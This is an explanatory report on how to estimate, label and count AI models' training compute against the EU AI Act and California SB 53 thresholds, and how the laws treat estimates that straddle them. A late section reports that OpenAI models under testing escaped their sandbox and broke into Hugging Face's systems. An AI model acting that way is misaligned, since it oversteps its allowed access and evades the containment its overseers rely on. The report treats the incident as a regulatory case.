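A copy of the database on the data-sharing site DataHub, updated in March 2026, has separate fields for models "estimated" to be over 10^25 FLOP and those that "may" be. It also has fields for a lower and an upper bound on each model's training compute, which a strict sort requires.

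## How should the labels, and the number of models above the line, be reported?

A published label is most useful when another person can repeat the calculation behind it, replace one input and see whether the label changes. Besides the best estimate and the label, an entry should therefore give the interval and its probability, the method, the definition of training compute, the threshold, the date and the evidence that would change the label. A count of models above the threshold needs similar detail, because different ways of counting the same list can give very different numbers.

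### A complete entry

Here is a full entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the EU threshold, using the estimate from Epoch AI's survey:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) |
| Best estimate | 3.4×10^25 FLOP |
| Interval | 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, assumed to be a 90% interval because the survey gives no probability |
| Method | Converted from the training cost, which Anthropic's comments put at a few tens of millions of dollars |
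| Definition of training compute | Pre-training and fine-tuning, with no separate allowance for private synthetic data |
| Threshold | Above 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) |
| Probability of being above | 97% |
| Label | Confidently above (cut-offs of 95% and 5%) |
| Dates | Estimate from mid-2025, label from December 2026 |
| Shared assumptions | Price per chip-hour and utilisation, which also affect other estimates based on cost |
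| What would change the label | With the same error factor, a best estimate under 3.0×10^25 would make the model unresolved. A reliable report of fewer than 5.6 million H100-hours would put it below the threshold, even at 50% utilisation. |

The definition in this entry leaves out compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the EU counts toward the threshold. Adding that compute wouldn't change this model's label, because the model is already above the line, but it could change the label of a model marked "below". The copy of Epoch's database on DataHub has separate fields for post-training compute and for compute used in distillation or synthetic data, so users can recalculate the total under another definition where those fields are filled in.

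Any other threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, would need its own probability and label.

Recording how each compute figure was estimated helps people avoid circular reasoning. Epoch AI advises anyone studying how compute affects test scores to leave out compute figures that were themselves estimated from test scores. Its database has a field for the estimation method, so users can filter out such figures.

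The date matters partly because the meaning of a label can change. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from before June 2024, defined "Likely" to mean that the estimator had made assumptions about some inputs but most of the key information was available. The label now means an error factor of 10. Epoch AI's changelog does not mention that older records were regraded when the definition changed, so some may still carry a label chosen under the earlier one.

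Units can also cause mistakes. The guide told contributors to record the size of a language dataset in words. A text usually has more tokens than words, so anyone who used the word count as the token count would underestimate the compute.

The guide's rules for showing calculations are worth copying. Epoch AI asked contributors to record each calculation and the source of each input, down to the page or figure. They had to link to a worked version of any calculation with more than about five terms. Reviewers did not have to repeat all the work, but they checked whether a value was plausible compared with similar models. Anyone who disputed a value had to explain why, ideally with a better estimate. If nobody could supply one, the team marked the record "Wrong".

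Epoch AI follows this practice in its current database notes for Llama 2 70B, which show both the hardware calculation and the calculation from parameters and tokens.

### Common misreadings

Some readers will take "unresolved" to mean "below", especially when a publisher lists the models above a threshold prominently and the doubtful ones elsewhere. The mistake can be serious. GPT-4, for example, is unresolved at 10^25 FLOP but has about a 90% chance of being above it. Printing that probability next to the label prevents the misreading, as does a plainer phrase such as "may be above 10^25 FLOP".

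A missing entry is even easier to misread, because filtering a spreadsheet for values above a threshold also removes blank cells. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them met its criteria for "notable" models, which include high citation counts and record test results, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Someone who downloaded the notable models and filtered for compute above 10^23 FLOP would have found about a quarter of the total. A model may also be missing because it is new, since Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release and adds others only from time to time. A list should therefore show "no estimate" as a separate category from "below".

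Readers can also mistake a rough total for an exact count. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), a news brief for compliance staff, reported that the number of models above the EU threshold had risen from 12 on 20 April 2026 to more than 30 on 2 May. It acknowledged that a change of method might explain part of the rise, but still warned that teams using the earlier figure were working from outdated data. A real increase of this size in 12 days is hard to believe, particularly as Epoch had already listed 33 models by mid-2025. The two figures probably came from different lists or different rules for inclusion. Including the date and counting rule with each figure would have let readers see whether the two were comparable.

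Epoch AI puts a small question mark beside speculative estimates on its graphs, but this warning is also lost when someone copies the number into an article.

### Words such as "likely"

Publishers could use words instead of percentages, as climate scientists and intelligence analysts do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. The two scales often give different words for the same probability:

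| Probability that a model is above | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |

Readers often don't follow either scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probability each one conveyed. The answers differed substantially from the IPCC's definitions, even among volunteers who could consult those definitions.

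Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work on a larger scale in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Putting the numerical range next to the term brought their answers closer to the official meaning, and this pattern held across the samples.

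Where the numbers appear matters too. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. On average, 32% of answers matched the official meaning when no definitions were given, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets directly after the term. Definitions that readers had to click or hover to see brought no substantial improvement. These experiments used statements about climate and intelligence, and specialists in AI policy might do better, but a publisher can't count on that. A glossary at the foot of a database is therefore unlikely to be enough.

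"Likely" is a particularly poor word for a model's chance of being above a threshold, because Epoch already uses it to describe the size of the error in a compute estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is labeled "Likely" but has only about a 49% chance of being above 10^25 FLOP. A reader who saw that label in a table about the EU threshold could easily think the model had probably crossed the threshold. "Confident" can mislead in the same way, since an estimate can be accurate within a factor of 3 without showing which side of the threshold the model is on. To avoid a similar confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

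It is safer to avoid "likely" as a label and to put a number after every other label each time it appears, as in "GPT-4: unresolved at 10^25 FLOP (90% chance of being above)". "Confidently above" should appear with its cut-off (at least 95%), because readers may otherwise take it to mean certain.

### Three ways to total a list

There are three reasonable ways to count the models above a threshold. The simplest is to count every model whose best compute estimate is above it. Another is to give a range, from the number of models confidently above it to the number that might be. The third is to add up the models' probabilities of being above it, which gives the expected number.

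These five models, with intervals based on the evidence described earlier, show the difference at 10^25 FLOP:

| Model | Best estimate (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) | Probability of being above | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 3.2×10^25 to 4.6×10^25 | over 99% | Confidently above |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 | 90% | Unresolved |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6×10^25 | 3.2×10^24 to 8.0×10^25 | 68% | Unresolved |
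| Inflection-2.5 | 8.4×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 to 1.8×10^25 | 30% | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 8×10^23 to 1.2×10^24 | under 1% | Confidently below |

- **Best-estimate count:** 3 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro)
- **Range:** 1 to 4
- **Sum of probabilities:** 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.68 + 0.30 + 0.00 ≈ 2.9

The best-estimate count is easy to understand, but it gives Gemini 1.5 Pro the same weight as Llama, whose classification is better established, and a small change in one estimate can change the count. For example, using the survey's adjusted figure of 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5 would raise the count from 3 to 4, if a model exactly at the threshold is included.

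The range is harder to misread, but it can be very wide. For Epoch's survey, it would run from at least 5 models to 55, which is the 33 listed models plus the 22 that Epoch could not rule out. The true number could be higher than 55, since the survey may have missed some models.

The sum of probabilities uses more of the evidence. If the individual probabilities are right, it equals the expected number of models above the line, whether or not the errors are independent. But it can't include a model that has no probability, so the estimator must assign one by judgement or report such models separately. A good summary for the five-model list would be "about 3 models above 10^25 FLOP, with 1 confidently above and 4 not ruled out".

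Whatever the method, the publisher also has to say what counts as one model. In its forecasts, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and its offshoot DeepSeek-R1 as a single model. Counting every released version separately would make the list much longer.

### Why errors inflate the count

Errors in compute estimates usually inflate the number of models counted above a threshold, even when estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, because there are fewer models at each higher level of compute. Suppose 100 models are somewhat below a threshold and 10 are somewhat above it, and errors put a tenth of each group on the wrong side. Ten models move up and one moves down, so the list shows 19 models above the threshold instead of 10.

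Astronomers know this as Eddington's bias, after Arthur Eddington, who in 1913 published a correction for the effect of measurement errors on counts such as those of stars by brightness. To work out its size for training compute, let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's true compute, and suppose that the number of models above any level x is:

N(x) = A × 10^(−αx)

A is a constant, and α describes how quickly models become rarer. If α = 1, there are ten times fewer models for each tenfold increase in compute. Each best estimate differs from the truth by an error e on the logarithmic scale, and these errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A model appears above the threshold T if x + e > T, which is the same as x > T − e. The expected number that appear above is therefore the average of N(T − e) over all possible errors:

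average of A × 10^(−α(T − e)) = N(T) × average of 10^(αe)

For a bell curve, the average of 10^(αe) is exp((α ln 10)²σ²/2). This is the factor by which errors inflate the best-estimate count:

| 90% error factor | σ | Inflation if α = 1 | Inflation if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 0.3 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| About 10 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.27 |

If α = 1 and the compute estimates are of the quality that Epoch labels "Likely", a list would include 26 models for every 10 that were really above the threshold.

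The formula assumes that the number of models falls with compute at the same rate well above and well below the threshold, that errors are equally large for all models and unrelated to their true compute, and that every model has an estimate. Real lists don't fully meet any of these conditions. For example, models without estimates are left out of the count, which lowers it and may offset some of the inflation.

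The rate at which models thin out as compute rises is also uncertain. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, and its survey found 33 above 10^25. The number therefore falls by a factor of about ten over two tenfold steps, which implies an α of about 0.5. But the first count probably misses more models than the second, so the true slope is probably steeper. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had best estimates above 10^26 in the survey, so the number fell by a factor of about 16 over the next tenfold step, which implies an α of about 1.2. Most of the models that errors push over the EU threshold come from just below it, so the inflation there is probably between the two columns. The α = 1 column is the better guide at 10^26 FLOP.

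Adding up probabilities leaves the bias in place and can make it worse. The lognormal formula centres the likely values on the best estimate, without allowing for the fact that more models have lower compute. The best estimates are already too spread out, and replacing each with a range of possible values spreads them out again. This squares the inflation factor, so with α = 1 it becomes about 1.6 for an error factor of 3 and 6.7 for an error factor of 10.

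The remedy is to lower each best estimate before calculating its probability. On the logarithmic scale, the reduction is α × ln 10 × σ². With α = 1, this divides the estimate by about 1.6 when σ is 0.3 and by about 6.7 when σ is 0.6. Under the same assumptions, the corrected probabilities add up to the right total.

The correction should apply only to estimates that ignore how common models are at each compute level. An estimator who has already considered how much compute similar developers usually use has made part of the adjustment, and applying the correction would repeat that part. For well-documented models such as Llama 3.1 405B, σ is so small that the correction barely changes the estimate.

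### Errors that several models share

An expected total does not measure how far the true number could be from it. If the errors are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all models, where p is each model's probability of being above the line. In the five-model list, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.7.

But errors are often shared, especially among models from one developer. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and it based its estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0×10^25) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10^26) partly on that figure. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet took only a fifth as much compute, and the other two estimates fell in proportion, the three figures would become about 7×10^24, 10^25 and 3×10^25. That one error would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet below the EU threshold and Claude Sonnet 4 right at it.

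A shared method can have the same effect across developers. Epoch inferred the compute of about seven models in the survey from test scores. If that method tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, all of these estimates could be too high.

To allow for this, the variance formula needs an extra term:

variance of the total = sum of p × (1 − p) + 2 × (sum of the covariances of all pairs)

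The covariance of two models' labels is the probability that both models are above the threshold minus the product of their separate probabilities. If the errors in their compute estimates tend to go in the same direction, the covariance is positive, and the number of models above the threshold becomes more uncertain.

In the five-model list, Inflection-2.5's estimate is 40% of GPT-4's, so any error in GPT-4's estimate carries over to it. Accounting for this shared error raises the chance that four models are above the threshold from 18% to 20%, and the chance that only one is above it from 2% to 3%. The effect is small because only two of the models share an error.

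Shared errors can make the total much more uncertain for a developer with many models near the threshold. Suppose a company has ten models, each with a 50% chance of being above the threshold. If the errors in their compute estimates are independent, there is an 89% chance that the true total is between 3 and 7. If half of the variance of each error comes from a shared source, such as the price the company paid for its chips, every total from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and the chance of 3 to 7 falls to 45%. If the whole error is shared, either all ten models are above the threshold or none are. The expected total is 5 in every case.

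Simulation is the easiest way to include shared errors when the list is longer. The estimator draws one random error for each developer or method and another for each model, applies both to the compute estimates, counts the models above the threshold, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 90% of the counts is a suitable range to publish. Someone has to judge how much of the error is shared, which is why the model entry above has a field for shared assumptions.

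### Forecasts of the number of models

There are two forecasts from spring 2025 of how many models would pass the thresholds. In April, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, both with 90% probability. They used Epoch's database of notable models to project how new models would be spread across levels of compute, then counted those above each threshold.

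A month later, Epoch AI published its own projections with an interactive tool. It first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, the price and performance of chips, and the length of the run. It then spread other models below that level in the pattern seen from 2010 to 2024, and counted how many passed each threshold. The results for 10^26 FLOP were:

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
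|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

Both forecasts depend on the kind of records described in this section. Epoch's forecast counted only models that would have a compute estimate. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable models that involved a new training run had one. Epoch thought that leaving out the rest would matter little because it projected that the share with an estimate would rise, from 61 of 88 models in 2025 to 140 of 155 in 2030. Yet Epoch itself noted that leading developers had been publishing fewer details.

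For the models it did include, Epoch listed chip performance, the length of runs and the distribution of compute as the sources of uncertainty behind its 80% intervals. It left out errors in the compute estimates, which would make the historical distribution look more spread out than it was. Epoch also tested its method on past data and found that two-year predictions missed by about 5 models on average and five-year predictions by 8.5. But it compared the predictions with its own later estimates, so the test could not detect errors in those estimates.

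The median projection was that 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, and that the first model above 10^27 would come about a year after the first above 10^26. Epoch dated the first model above 10^26 to February 2025. The largest training runs appear to have grown more slowly than projected. In a summary available in September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Of the models with later figures in the previous section, only Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 have best estimates above 10^26.

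Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an online publication about AI, gives two reasons for a slowdown. Developers had found that reasoning techniques improved their models more cheaply than larger pre-training runs, and they were short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. Completing such a run in about three months would have used around half of OpenAI's supply. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

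This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too high, because many of the leading models released in 2026 have no public compute figure. Some of them may well be above 10^26 or even 10^27 FLOP. The figures that are public are uncertain too. Transformer reports that some people thought xAI had already completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. If Epoch's figure for Grok 4 has an error factor of 31, there is about a 37% chance that the model is above 10^27.

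Revisions to the data have also changed the count without any new training. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP rose by one when Epoch raised its estimate for GPT-4.5, and fell by one when it removed its estimate for Claude Opus 4. Forecasters who want others to be able to score their forecasts should therefore specify in advance the database, the date it will be checked, the counting rule and how to treat models without an estimate.

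## What do the laws do with a model whose estimate straddles the line?

A database can label a model unresolved, but the AI laws only divide models into those above the threshold, whose developers have extra duties, and the rest. If an estimate straddles the threshold, either the developer takes on duties it may not owe or the public goes without protections that legislators intended. The EU handles this mainly by telling developers how to estimate compute and when to report. California, New York and Illinois set a threshold and leave developers to decide whether their models exceed it.

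### The EU procedure

The European Commission described the procedure in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines don't bind providers (the companies that put models on the EU market), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) described the July text as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt once it was translated into all EU languages.

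A provider follows these steps:

1. Before the large pre-training run starts, it estimates the total compute the model will take. The Commission considers this feasible because companies plan such runs and allocate chips in advance.
2. If the estimate meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most.
3. If the estimate is lower, it monitors actual and expected compute throughout training and the rest of the model's life, including any later development of its own. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has crossed the threshold or will do so.
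4. In the notification, it gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the figure, including any approximations.

Providers may use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission also expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainties.

Suppose a provider plans to run 4,000 H100 chips for 70 days at 40% utilisation. The hardware formula gives 9.6×10^24 FLOP, so the provider doesn't have to notify anyone yet. If utilisation turns out to be 42%, the total passes 10^25 on the last day. Four extra days at the planned rate would also push it over, as would later fine-tuning that added 5%. The provider should be able to anticipate any of these, because it can count its chip-hours as they accumulate. For a provider, most of the uncertainty is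 therefore temporary. The Commission cites estimates made before the end of training as one reason it allows a margin.

### What a 30% margin implies

If R is the reported estimate, the margin allows a true total from 0.7R to 1.3R. The threshold T lies inside that range when:

0.7R < T < 1.3R, or equivalently T/1.3 < R < T/0.7

Estimates between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 FLOP therefore straddle the 10^25 threshold. The next table applies the margin to four models from earlier sections, assuming their developers' estimates match Epoch AI's. It does not account for release dates or whether the developers offer the models in the EU.

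| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Range within 30% | Straddles 10^25? | What the provider would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8×10^24 | 5.5×10^24 to 1.01×10^25 | Yes, barely | Keep monitoring |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7×10^24 | 6.8×10^24 to 1.26×10^25 | Yes | Keep monitoring |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1×10^25 | 7.7×10^24 to 1.43×10^25 | Yes | Notify |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8×10^25 | 1.26×10^25 to 2.3×10^25 | No | Notify |

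The interval rule would leave three of these models unresolved. Under the guidelines, each has a definite answer because the duty to notify depends on the estimated value, not the range around it. This amounts to requiring notification when the probability that a model's compute exceeds the threshold is above about 50%, with no guard band.

Another passage in the guidelines suggests a lower cut-off. The Commission says a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The Commission doesn't give a probability for the 30% margin, but if it is a 90% interval, a model estimated at 9.5×10^24 FLOP has about a 39% chance of being above 10^25. It is unclear whether that counts as reasonably likely. The detailed instructions refer only to the estimated value, so the provider could fairly conclude that it only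 has to keep monitoring.

A reported figure of 1.0×10^25, such as Inflection-2's, could be rounded from a value slightly above or below the threshold. The Act's presumption applies only above 10^25, but the Commission asks providers to notify it when their estimate "meets" the threshold, so a provider with this figure would be safer notifying.

The margin describes how accurate the estimate should be and doesn't move the threshold. A model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP is above the threshold even if its provider had estimated 9.5×10^24 in good faith. The provider's additional duties begin when the model crosses the threshold. The guidelines leave open whether an estimate within the margin would excuse a late notification.

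### The incentive to report just under the threshold

A provider whose best estimate is slightly above 10^25 FLOP can avoid the duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and security by arriving at a slightly lower number. It records that number in the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and doesn't have to send it to the Commission unless officials ask. Providers of some open-source models don't have to keep this documentation, as long as the model doesn't carry systemic risk.

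An estimate just under 10^25 is within the 30% margin as long as the true total is no more than 1.3×10^25. The margin applies to a provider's best judgement, so a company that believes the total is 1.2×10^25 is not entitled to report 9.9×10^24. However, a slightly lower assumption about utilisation, or a narrower reading of which synthetic data counts, could account for the whole difference. Officials would find it hard to prove that the company had chosen either in bad faith.

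The main deterrent is that the Commission can investigate. It can request information, evaluate the model and impose the fines described at the start. If a provider has failed to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk. The provider's duties then date from when the model crossed the threshold, not from the designation, so failing to notify gives the provider no legal protection.

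The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. Its scientific panel can prompt this with a formal alert. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission's power to designate removes much of the advantage of keeping a very capable model just below 10^25 FLOP.

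These checks are still new. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including any such models in Epoch's mid-2025 survey.

### Who has to prove what

Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which means they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but the Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider. The evidence could include test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. Measures to reduce the risk don't count, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk they address.

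The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the provider see a draft and respond. The provider of a model only slightly above the threshold has a somewhat better case, because the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

The guidelines don't assign the burden of proof when the compute figure itself is disputed. Presumably the Commission would have to show that a model had crossed the threshold before fining its provider for not reporting it, since the duty to report depends on the crossing. Under the ISO standard for machine parts described earlier, uncertainty counts against whoever has to prove the point. By that rule, an outside estimate with an interval of 5×10^24 to 5×10^25 FLOP would be too weak to support a fine, but it would be a good reason to request the provider's training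 records. If those records established the crossing, any remaining doubt about the model's capabilities would count against the provider.

### When does a provider know?

The AI Act's two-week period can start when a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, so the meaning of "know" matters. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research service, listed the points at which a provider learns more about its final compute:

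| Stage | Usual timing | Knowledge of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the hardware | 3–12 months before training | Very uncertain |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Still quite uncertain |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | More reliable, though plans may change |
| Committing chips to the run | Days to 2 weeks before | High confidence |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Complete certainty |

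The researchers recommended notification when the provider commits its chips, because by then it has a reliable estimate but hasn't used most of the compute. Their timings are approximate and not entirely consistent. The table puts this point at most two weeks before training, whereas the study's summary recommends a first notification that would typically come three to four weeks before training. Developers disclose little about how they plan training runs, so the researchers relied partly on informal conversations with employees.

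Erben and colleagues asked regulators to set clear standards for "reasonable certainty" that a model will cross the threshold, but didn't suggest a probability. Their phrase sounds stricter than the Commission's "reasonably likely", so a provider that saw a 60% chance of crossing might have to notify under the Commission's wording but not under theirs. They published the study in October 2025, three months after the guidelines, although the expert group they belonged to had already advised the Commission.

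They would also have asked providers for the shortest and longest planned training times, which would give the Commission a range of compute estimates. In the earlier example, a plan for 60 to 80 days would give 8.2×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Officials would see that the run might cross the threshold, even though the provider's central estimate was below it.

This approach assumes that a training run has a clear beginning. Some developers may move to continuous training, where a model's compute rises gradually as they keep updating it. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggested that a provider give notice when it commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

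They also considered having regulators check a reported figure by requiring estimates from both hardware and parameters, and treating a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This could expose a grossly false figure, but it couldn't settle a dispute over a 30% difference, because the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when everyone is honest. A provider could also invent figures that agree with each other. Records from the cloud company that supplied the chips would be better evidence, but it is unclear whether the Act lets regulators obtain them.

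The study suggests finding unreported models by monitoring large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers and estimating compute from test scores. An outside estimate could therefore start an inquiry in the EU. But inquiries based on test scores would sometimes involve developers that had simply trained their models efficiently.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53 applies to developers that "have trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law can therefore cover a developer before the model's training compute reaches 10^26 operations, so developers in California also need to forecast the total. But SB 53 sets no margin of error, prescribes no estimation method, and gives no deadline for telling the state that a model has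 crossed the threshold.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the state's confidential reporting system. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists two kinds of submission that developers can make, neither of which is a notice about compute: reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

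New York and Illinois use the same definition of a frontier model, so they have the same gap. The disclosure statements that developers file will at least show which large developers consider themselves covered. A developer that believes its model's training compute is just below 10^26 operations has no reason to file one, and Illinois's yearly audits will apply only to companies that are already covered.

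| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Margin of error | 30% of the reported estimate | None | None | None |
| Filing that shows who is covered | Notification within two weeks | None | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement |

Outsiders have disagreed about which developers California's law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs and that no model meets it, yet counts five to eight companies as subject to the law. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier version of the bill, named OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have crossed the threshold. The estimates for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 in earlier sections support the post and contradict Brookings'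 claim that current training runs are several orders of magnitude below the threshold.

A year after SB 53 passed, it was still an open question which companies should be subject to the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists this among the design choices facing California. It describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say.

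That power is limited for compute. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But ARI, an advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An outside compute estimate could prompt an inquiry in the same way. The California Legislature also gave the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but a suspicion that a model has crossed the threshold is not an incident.

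California also lacks the EU's power to designate a capable model whose compute is too low. According to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by excluding models below the compute threshold. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations is therefore outside the law however capable it is, so an error in estimating compute matters more than in the EU.

### Did the compute threshold exempt the Hugging Face intrusion?

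In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. California officials have said OpenAI didn't have to report this under SB 53. It's not entirely clear from public accounts whether that was because of the models' compute or the law's definition of an incident.

The main source is CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a legislative hearing on 10 August. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the state had received any reports through its new system. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. Bauer-Kahan then listed several possible thresholds, including a spending threshold, death or injury to 50 people, a billion dollars in damage and a "flat threshold" (probably a mistranscription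 of "FLOP threshold"), but Snow didn't say which applied.

Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was no secret that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. But in the transcript she raises the definition of a reportable loss of control separately, as a "secondary problem", so her earlier remark is more likely to be about which companies the law covers.

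Other evidence suggests that the definition of an incident is the reason. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, gives separate tests for coverage (10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue) and for reporting (death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the reporting rule similarly and adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

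Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on that scale, so under these accounts the incident would not have been reportable whatever the models' training compute. Snow also said that Cal OES had since briefed AI developers on their reporting obligations under SB 53, which suggests that officials think the law covers at least some of them. The definition of an incident is therefore the better-supported explanation, but Snow's answer doesn't rule out the compute threshold as another reason.

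Although OpenAI fell outside the reporting rule, California's Attorney General sued the company in November under the state's Unfair Competition Law (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit also alleges a public nuisance. As these reports describe them, neither claim depends on how much compute the models took to train.

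### Which default is better?

Where a law is silent, regulators and courts need a default for models whose estimates straddle the threshold. Treating such models as covered effectively lowers the threshold, and treating them as not covered raises it. The size of the change depends on who makes the estimate. At 10^25 FLOP, the effective thresholds would be:

| Estimate | Unresolved models covered | Unresolved models not covered |
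|---|---|---|
| The provider's own, within 30% | 7.7×10^24 | 1.43×10^25 |
| An outsider's, error factor 3 | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^25 |
| An outsider's, error factor 10 | 10^24 | 10^26 |

The default affects only a narrow band of models if developers make the estimates, but it can move the threshold tenfold in either direction if the estimates are rough ones made by outsiders. Most legislators would not knowingly leave a change that large to a default.

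The best argument for covering unresolved models is that a developer whose model is below the threshold can usually resolve the doubt easily by showing the regulator its training logs. Covering these models also gives developers a reason to disclose their compute. Exempting them would reward secrecy, because the less a company publishes, the wider the interval and the harder it is to show that its model is above the threshold. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI thought were at or over 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, only about five could be confidently placed above that level from outside evidence.

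Covering every unresolved model would have drawbacks too. It would have brought in all 55 models from Epoch's survey, including the 22 that Epoch thought were probably below the threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can thoroughly assess only a limited number. Some of the extra models would come from small companies, and others would be covered only because efficient training had made them score well. This default is also hard to reconcile with fines, because a company should be able to tell in advance whether a law applies to it, and it shouldn't be punished just because an outsider can't rule out that its model is above the threshold.

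These objections to imposing the full set of duties are much weaker against a duty to answer a question. A regulator could treat a straddling estimate as enough to request the developer's own figure, method and records, but not enough to impose a fine or the heavier duties. If the developer refused, the regulator could presume that the model was above the threshold, since the developer would have chosen to leave the uncertainty unresolved.

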